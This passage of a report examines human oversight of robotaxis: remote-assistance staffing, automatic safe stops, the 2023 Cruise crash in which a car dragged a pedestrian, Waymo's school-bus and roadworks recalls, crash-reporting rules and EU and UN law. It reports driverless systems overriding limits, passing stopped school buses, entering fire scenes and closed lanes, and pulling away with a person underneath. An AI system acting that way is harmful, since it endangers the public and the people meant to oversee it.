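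The remaining work is also harder to do well. A worker who used to see a flooded road every week may now see one every few months, without the quick questions that used to come in between. A company can keep its workers busy by putting fewer of them on duty, which avoids some of the boredom seen in Cummings's experiment, but it can't easily give them practice at rare events outside a simulator.

Cutting the team also leaves fewer people for an emergency. If every car needs 30 seconds of help at once, a worker overseeing 43 vehicles takes 21 minutes to help them all, and a worker overseeing 200 takes 100 minutes. A fleet that needs very little help on a normal day could therefore cope worse with a blackout than one that needs more, unless its cars can manage without help. The staffing ratio should depend on the largest number of cars likely to need help at once rather than on average demand.

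A company can also run fewer cars when its workers are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its workers' workload in real time, and that it will call in more workers, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. This works best if the company acts early, because workers must still answer requests from cars already on the road. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

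## How a vehicle stops when no person can help

A driverless vehicle must be able to make itself safe when the remote workers are busy, the connection has failed or there is no time to ask anyone. It tries to reach a state called the minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. According to summaries at GlobalAutoRegs, this year's draft UN rules replace the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in places with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

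### From trigger to standstill

The process can start when a sensor fails, the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or its collision detector registers an impact. The software works out what the car can still do and chooses a stop within those abilities. Once the car has stopped, it goes into park and turns on its hazard lights. If it cannot continue, staff come to collect it.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked faults in five "degraded states", which appear in the crash reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission:

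| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Works until the end of its shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| DS3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Switches to a backup system and slows gradually, steering clear of places such as junctions |
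| DS5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car with the most serious faults stops in the most exposed place, its traffic lane, because reaching a safer one takes time and working equipment. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in its lane in 7.5 seconds and 113 metres. If it first spends 5 seconds moving to the hard shoulder, it needs 12.5 seconds and 263 metres. Driving on to an exit 2 km away at 20 m/s takes 100 seconds. Throughout that time the car needs power, brakes, steering and sensors that detect the traffic around it, so designers have to provide a backup for each. To pull over, it also has to locate the edge of the road.

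A lost connection is different because nothing on the car has failed. The car can still detect traffic and steer, so it could pull over or drive to a car park. Stopping in its lane, as the robotaxis in Wuhan reportedly did, leaves these abilities unused. But the further the car drives, the more likely it is to meet something it needs help with.

### Who can order a stop

People can also tell a vehicle to stop, but some commands take much longer than others:

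| Who gives the command | How | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Asks the car to pull over | Seconds to minutes, while the car finds a place |
| Remote worker | Sends an instruction, if the company's system allows it | Tenths of a second over the network, plus the time to connect, look and decide |
| Fleet operator | Suspends the service or closes an area | Minutes to almost an hour, as in the San Francisco power cut |
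| Police or fire crew | Signals by hand, lights or siren | Almost immediately, if the software recognises the signal |
| Police or fire crew | Speaks to the company through the car or a hotline | Usually minutes |

Hand signals are a police officer's quickest way to command a driverless car, but they work only if the software responds correctly. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, an Austin police lieutenant says the cars often fail to respond to officers' signals, contrary to what Waymo had told the police. The software must also retain a signal when the officer is out of view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic, then rolled forward into a collision after passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer and the junction looked clear. Waymo recalled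 4,488 vehicles to correct the software.

The UN's draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists instructions such as "pull over", "move out of the way" and "stop after a collision". The software does not have to follow all of them by itself, because manufacturers may rely on remote intervention or on an officer driving the car, though both are slower than a hand signal.

### Why a stop button is hard to design

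The EU AI Act mentions a "stop" button as one way to halt a high-risk system safely. A workshop saw is soon harmless once a button cuts its power, but a car at 30 m/s needs more than four seconds of hard braking to stop, and once it has stopped in a traffic lane, the car behind may hit it.

A level crossing is a worse place to stop. Suppose a car 5 metres long is travelling at 8 m/s when it reaches the tracks, and the stretch a train could hit is 10 metres long. If a passenger presses the button at that moment and the car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 8 metres, on the tracks. If it keeps going, it clears that stretch in under two seconds. If there is a queue on the far side, neither choice is safe, and the car should not have entered the crossing. Local News Matters lists stopped trains among the effects of Waymo's stoppages during the power cut.

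A passenger's stop button should usually make the car stop at the next safe place. That suits a passenger who feels ill, but not one who has seen a child the car has failed to detect. It also leaves the choice of stopping place to software the passenger no longer trusts. A button wired straight to the brakes would avoid these problems, but it could also stop the car on a level crossing or let a drunk passenger brake suddenly. A car could have both buttons, but then a frightened passenger would have to choose the right one in about a second.

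### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

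She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical causes, concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman, drawing on the same report, writes that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The distances support his claim by a narrow margin. At that speed, the car needs 4.8 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², which leaves the software about 0.2 seconds to respond, too little time for a person who needs a full second.

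The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. What happened next was much easier to avoid, because the car only had to stay there. But she was so close to the bodywork that its LiDAR had detected little of her except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, and the collision detector classified the impact as a side collision. The software would have selected an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one it selected a pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognise this as a stopping place.

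The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body held back one of the wheels, the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault it might have gone on for 30 metres. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

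Cruise's remote workers, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. If one of them had been able to order a stop and had understood the scene in one second, the command would have arrived 6.3 seconds after the impact, allowing 0.3 seconds for network delay. The car had begun to stop half a second earlier because of the wheel fault.

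Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for these workers before moving. Waiting would have made the workers a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, and ten seconds might have been enough. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because of public criticism of stranded robotaxis.

The remote link proved useful about eight minutes after the crash, when rescuers used it to ask the workers to keep the car still. A bystander called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had.

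### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day, intending to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The part showing the dragging did not play for NHTSA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The DMV says its video ended when the car first stopped, but most of the Cruise staff present remember playing all of it. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud to either agency.

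NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise's written reports after one day and ten days did not mention the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and, later, a $500,000 criminal fine.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review these disclosures, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.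 That is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, and the official account deserves more weight.

### Vehicles in the way of emergency crews

Some driverless cars have obstructed emergency crews by stopping, and others by driving into places the crews had closed.

In June 2023 a Cruise car stopped a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco, and crews had to go round it, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes* (2023). In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that an officer spoke to the company through the car and had it moved within minutes. On 14 September an empty Waymo was in a standoff with an Austin fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. A San Francisco fire official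 told WIRED that Waymos' "default is to freeze" and that they often block fire stations.

Other cars kept going when they should have stopped. In February 2026 a Waymo drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta, according to Machine Herald's (2026) summary of TechCrunch reporting. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke on 20 June, and that the company recalled its whole fleet. On 6 November a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It was one of several incidents that led California to ban the company's driverless cars from freeways that month, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

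There is no complete count of how often these vehicles interfere with emergency crews. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, but these also include problems in construction zones and failures to yield to pedestrians. Hundreds of incidents is a small number compared with Waymo's more than 400,000 trips a week. But crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances, so Waymo's low crash rate is not evidence that such delays are rare. Researchers at UC Berkeley are surveying emergency crews about their experiences, according to FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026).

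In July 2026 NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. In its letter, the agency called the failure to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The agency wanted the companies' solutions by the end of July. The incidents in September and November came after that deadline.

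### What crews can do

An emergency worker can sometimes switch a car to manual mode and drive it away without relying on the company's software, but this takes someone away from the emergency. During a grass fire beside a California motorway in August 2025, police told traffic to reverse, and a Waymo could not. A remote worker called the emergency services, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a car park, Machine Herald reports. Crews also need to recognise the vehicle and know its controls, so the Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed guides for them.

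Calling a hotline avoids the need to drive the car, but dispatchers who called Waymo's during the power cut were kept on hold. Companies can also close an area to their vehicles, which keeps more cars from arriving but does not remove those already inside.

San Francisco had several of these tools ready for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo had restricted where people could order its cars, put an employee in the city's emergency centre and provided a team to drive stuck cars by hand. Even so, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), reports of stalled cars came in more than two hours before the show. Several of the cars had run out of battery, so no remote command could move them.

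Texas now requires emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A 2026 California law deals with blocked vehicles.

### Whether a safe stop is enough

The argument for relying on automatic stops is that a car that can always make itself safe does not need a person who can react quickly. This is convincing for braking, because a remote worker needs longer to connect and understand the scene than a car at city speed needs to stop. Even in the Cruise crash, the woman would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

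A stationary car is safe only if it has stopped in a suitable place. Fortune (2025) reported that during the power cut some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve round them. On 18 November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars blocked flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Driving on can also be unsafe. In May the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

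Automatic stopping removes the need for a person who can act in a split second, but someone may still have to decide when and where the car should move again. That person often has many seconds, and sometimes minutes, which is enough for effective control if they can reach the car. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that regulators test both the car's default action in an unusual situation and whether authorised people can reliably override it.

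Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. If the disaster also cut the mobile network, crews couldn't reach remote workers or hotlines and would have to move the cars by hand. At ten minutes per car, moving 100 cars would take nearly 17 hours of crew time.

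## How fleets are monitored and corrected

A safe stop deals with only one car on one occasion, so the company then has to keep the rest of the fleet from making the same mistake. The cars run much the same software, so thousands of them probably share the fault, but one correction can also reach them all within days. Baum and Laux call this kind of correction asynchronous oversight.

### From a log entry to a new release

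Driverless cars record sensor data and the software's predictions and decisions. A large fleet produces too many recordings for people to watch in full. If 3,000 cars each drive for ten hours a day, watching their recordings in real time would take 3,750 people working eight-hour shifts. Software therefore selects events for people to review, such as collisions, hard braking or apparent traffic violations. Passengers, police and the public report others.

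People can correct only the mistakes that the monitoring system flags. Hard braking is easy to flag because it shows up clearly in the car's data. Driving past a stopped school bus may leave no such sign, so an engineer has to write a rule to detect that specific mistake.

Reviewers decide whether a flagged event was an error, engineers look for the cause, and managers decide how urgent the problem is and whether to restrict the cars in the meantime. Engineers then change the software and test it, usually on recorded and simulated situations. The company can release the new version to a few cars first. This limits the harm if the update introduces a new fault, but leaves the old fault in the other cars for longer.

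The last step is to check that the fault is gone, which is slow when the fault is rare. Suppose a fault appears at random about once in a million miles. If the correction did nothing, the fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving three million miles without a recurrence. Waymo's cars cover that distance in less than a week. For a fault that appears once in 100 million miles, the same check takes 300 million miles, or about 75 weeks at 4 million miles a week.

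### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for pupils. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described how it found and fixed one cause. The table adds dates from NHTSA and school districts in Atlanta and Austin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Atlanta's schools record their first violation by a Waymo |
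| Mid-September | A software release dated 20 August reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first event it later links to that release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a correction outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The correction reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 19 violations |
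| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly conclude that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The correction stopped cars from putting clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus. The process meant to remove faults had introduced this one, even though the release had presumably passed Waymo's tests.

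Waymo's monitoring detected the problem about a week after the release had spread through the fleet, but the fix did not reach the last car until 56 days after the first known event. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for that period, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days. The recall came after the cars had been repaired and required no further changes to them.

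The diagnosis also left some violations unexplained. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses, which implies that some cars did so before the rise. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May, so the August release cannot have caused the earliest. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November.

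Outsiders learned of the problem largely by luck. A media report about a car in Atlanta prompted the federal inquiry, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The same case led Austin's school district to check video from its buses' stop-arm cameras, which it had installed to catch human drivers. The district's bus drivers had not reported any violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

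On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that updates were in place. The district replied in a letter of 20 November that there had been five violations since then. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain the later violations. The district had counted 23 violations by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In at least one, on 12 January, a remote worker's wrong answer sent the car past the bus, so correcting the software's priorities would not have been enough to prevent it.

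The district also asked Waymo to stop driving at the times pupils board and leave buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused. Waymo could argue that a pause would have moved its passengers into human-driven cars, which have more injury crashes and also pass school buses. But the pause would have lasted only a few hours a day, and Waymo did not yet know whether its correction had worked.

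NHTSA opened its query a year later because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was complete, according to its summary. This shows that the violations continued, but they may not have become more frequent, because the fleet had grown and people were looking harder for them. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times.

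If that is right, something has probably improved. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance about one time in 20, and ten school weeks without one almost never. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation and acting on it, and outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's cars now meet as many buses as before. Better software, better answers from remote workers or different routes could each explain the record.

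Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Testing this claim requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and other vehicles encounter stopped school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that cameras on all 519 of Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. That is about 194 a week over a 36-week school year, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about 0.8% of the total. Before the correction, Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share.

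### Restricting the fleet before the cause is known

Waymo twice restricted its cars' motorway driving after they drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo's Field Safety Committee imposed the first restriction until the company had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The committee met the next day and restricted motorway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

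A restriction can take effect long before anyone has diagnosed the fault. The new software started to reach the cars on 16 June, four weeks after the committee's decision. Without the restriction, the fleet would have kept driving on motorways with a known fault during those weeks.

The software correction made the cars better at recognising roadworks and slowed them down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks. Cars began returning to motorways on 25 June.

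On 5 November, 19 weeks later, three Waymos drove into roadworks on a motorway near Burlingame, California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state's DMV as saying that this happened despite the earlier corrective actions. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the problem. Waymo then suspended motorway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing there with people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

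The November cases may have had a different cause from those in May. Roadworks vary much more than school buses do, and a correction that works for one arrangement of cones may fail with another. But in both cases the same kind of mistake came back even though Waymo could update every car within weeks, so a completed update is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed.

California's DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that gave it the power to restrict where or how a fleet operates and let police cite the company for its cars' violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

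### What companies must report in the United States

Most of the public data on automated driving comes from crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
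|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or an airbag deployment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the next month | No report |

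A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. These are among the most useful details for finding out why the system failed.

The order covers only crashes, not violations like those in Austin. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry within a week. In Atlanta, where no car hit anyone, the federal inquiry began five months after the first recorded violation.

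The reports also omit mileage, without which a rise in crashes can't be compared with growth in driving. The *Los Angeles Times* analysis *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined requests to add fleet mileage, near-misses or independent checks to its crash-reporting order. It argued that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, that it can ask for mileage in an investigation, and that verification would delay the reports. The concern about delay is reasonable, because an investigator needs to hear of a crash while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA also objected to the extra work, which is less convincing for mileage. It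 estimates that reporting takes about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, or some 175 hours each, and a fleet operator already knows how far its cars have driven.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) adds that the amended order does little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and complaints. The order expires in April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

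California's best-known figures have long been its disengagement reports, in which companies list the times when a test driver or the system ended automated driving. These give some idea of how a company's testing is going but are a poor way to compare companies. Each company has some discretion over which disengagements count, and can lower its figure by testing on easier streets or telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The reports also cover only testing, so they leave out the driverless cars that carry most of the passengers. The state's Public Utilities Commission has collected more relevant data on passenger services, including the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut.

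### Data recorders and the UN monitoring rules

Investigators can learn more from a recorder in the car than from a company's summary, but only if the recorder saved data from the relevant moment. UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to log when the system is switched on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. Detailed recordings of speed and movement take more storage, so a recorder usually keeps them only when an event triggers it.

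Choosing which events should trigger a recorder to save data is difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two industry groups, OICA and CLEPA, told the UN working group that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles if the recorder has to keep its data for several months. They preferred a detected collision as the trigger. A recorder with that trigger would have saved nothing useful when the cars in Austin drove smoothly past the buses.

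The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor and report continuously on how their systems perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and fit vehicles with a recorder whose safety data is available for oversight.

How much this will reveal depends on what companies must report. The draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes report templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". SAE proposed that the guidance treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. This would spare regulators many trivial reports. But a manufacturer that analyses its own failures could decide that passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not severe enough, even though monitoring is meant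 to allow action before someone is hurt.

The working group has listed the practical side of in-service monitoring for future work, along with remote assistance, which the first version of the rules does not address.

### How often remote workers intervene

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote workers intervene. His office's report does not quote their reasons. A company could fairly object that the number is easy to misread. Waymo's cars resolve most requests before a worker answers, and some requests only concern whether the car is clean, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that people are doing the driving. Competitors could also use the number to judge how advanced a company's software is.

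Markey's office argues that companies that make bold claims about safety and autonomy owe the public an account of how much help their cars need. It considers Tesla's refusal to give one especially serious because Tesla's workers can drive the cars themselves. Outsiders also need to know how often cars need help to judge whether a company has enough workers on duty.

The risk that people will misread the figures is a reason to publish more detail, such as separate counts for cleaning, route advice and remote driving. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold the content of the requests than their number. It might also justify delaying publication of the figures by some months.

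A 2025 survey repeats a figure of 0.3 requests for help per thousand miles in 2023, but the figure's origin is unclear and it does not fit what Waymo has disclosed about its staffing. In early 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 24,000 miles an hour with about 70 remote workers on duty. At 0.3 requests per thousand miles, those workers would have received about seven requests an hour in total, or one each every ten hours. Waymo would not employ so many people for so little work, so the figure must describe another company or count something much narrower.

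### Figures that would let outsiders judge

NHTSA has already shown what a useful set of questions looks like. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, how the company first learned of each incident, and what part remote workers played. Regular publication of similar figures would let outsiders judge oversight without waiting for an investigation:

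| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Miles driven with and without a person at the wheel, by city and software version | Whether more incidents mean worse driving or only more cars, and whether an update made things worse |
| Encounters with school buses, roadworks and emergency scenes, and the number of failures in each | How often the cars get difficult situations wrong |
| Share of incidents reported by outsiders that the company had already flagged | How much the company's filter misses |
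| Time from the first event to a restriction and to a correction, and any recurrences | How fast and how reliably the company corrects faults |
| Remote requests per thousand miles by type, the longest waits and the share of wrong answers | Whether remote workers can help in time and get it right |

The share of recorded violations that the company had already flagged is probably the most informative measure, because it shows how well the company detects violations, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose bus cameras record 15 violations and the company's software had flagged 12 of them. The software then finds about 80% of such events, so if it has flagged 40 across the fleet, the true number is probably nearer 50. This assumes that the software does as well on streets without cameras, which an auditor could check by reviewing a random sample of drives.

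Some of these figures could do harm if regulators looked at them alone. A company under pressure to reduce requests for remote help could set its cars to make fewer of them, even when the cars need help. Publishing the number of requests alongside the number of failures would make this harder to hide.

In June 2026 the American regulator NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make companies more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The following month it invited comments on new guidance that would cover remote assistance and safety management, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA is also planning a rule that would identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving, according to the Office of Management and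 Budget, but so far the plan only calls for public comment.

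## What the law requires and who answers for a failure

Laws on automated driving can require a company to monitor its fleet, and they specify who must be able to intervene. They also determine who pays compensation, loses a permit or stands trial when nobody intervenes in time, and these are often different parties.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's general rule on human oversight applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing and employment, as well as safety components of products. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

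Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The duty applies to the product's design, so a manual telling drivers to stay alert would probably not satisfy it unless the car also helped them stay alert.

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the Autopilot investigations, a carmaker would struggle to argue that a driver using a phone was unforeseeable.

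Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a steering wheel that always overrides the software. It can also identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, such as keeping a certain number of remote workers on duty.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table gives a vehicle example for each point.

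| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A driver knows that the cameras are weak in low sun |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A remote worker doesn't approve a path just because the software proposed it |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A display shows whether the car is braking for a pedestrian or has only detected one |
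| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | An operator keeps cars off flooded streets |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar | A passenger's request brings the car to a safe stopping place |

These points cover noticing, understanding and authority, but none mentions time. A court could read a time requirement into the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, since oversight that always comes too late is not effective. Point (b) requires only awareness of over-reliance, but Green's evidence suggests that people told to check a machine's advice still defer to it.

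Paragraph 5 requires two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities. It does not apply to driving.

### Why Article 14 does not bind cars directly

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, an authority has to approve it under vehicle laws that are separate from the AI Act. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems covered by those laws from nearly all its requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight.

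Instead, the Act amended the vehicle laws. The most relevant is Regulation 2019/2144, under which the Commission writes technical rules for automated vehicles. When the Commission adopts new rules on AI safety components, it must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 49*, it should consider each sector's technical features when doing this and not interfere with existing approval and enforcement arrangements.

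Taking a requirement into account is a weaker obligation than complying with it. The Commission could decide, for example, that a reliable automatic stop protects passengers better than a stop button. Carmakers would then follow the Commission's vehicle rule, even if it differed from what Article 14 requires of other high-risk systems.

An AI system that manages a city's traffic lights can be high-risk in its own right and so fall directly under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, while the software that steers a bus through the same junction falls under vehicle law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules, and those for uses such as traffic management now apply from December 2027. It did not change the wording of Article 14 or bring type-approved vehicles under it.

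*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles. It provides for an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator, as Newly Possible explains. Either can switch the system on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm certain manoeuvres or change the route, but neither drives the vehicle. The Commission has since amended the rules to cover more than "dual-mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive, and to bring several definitions closer to the UN's.

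Member states decide most questions of liability for crashes. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured in a crash will be able to claim against the manufacturer of the driving software without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

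### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Britain and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each of these members then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

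The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

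The UN framework distinguishes features that can hand over to a fallback user from features that cannot. The fallback user must be in the vehicle and, according to Newly Possible's summary of the text, must be seated correctly, able to drive and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. Another provision concerns where the person is looking. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides the relevant area into zones such as the windscreen, side windows and mirrors. A car can check whether someone has looked at a mirror, but not whether they noticed what was in it.

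A feature without a fallback user has to handle leaving its operational design domain on its own. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that features with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules.

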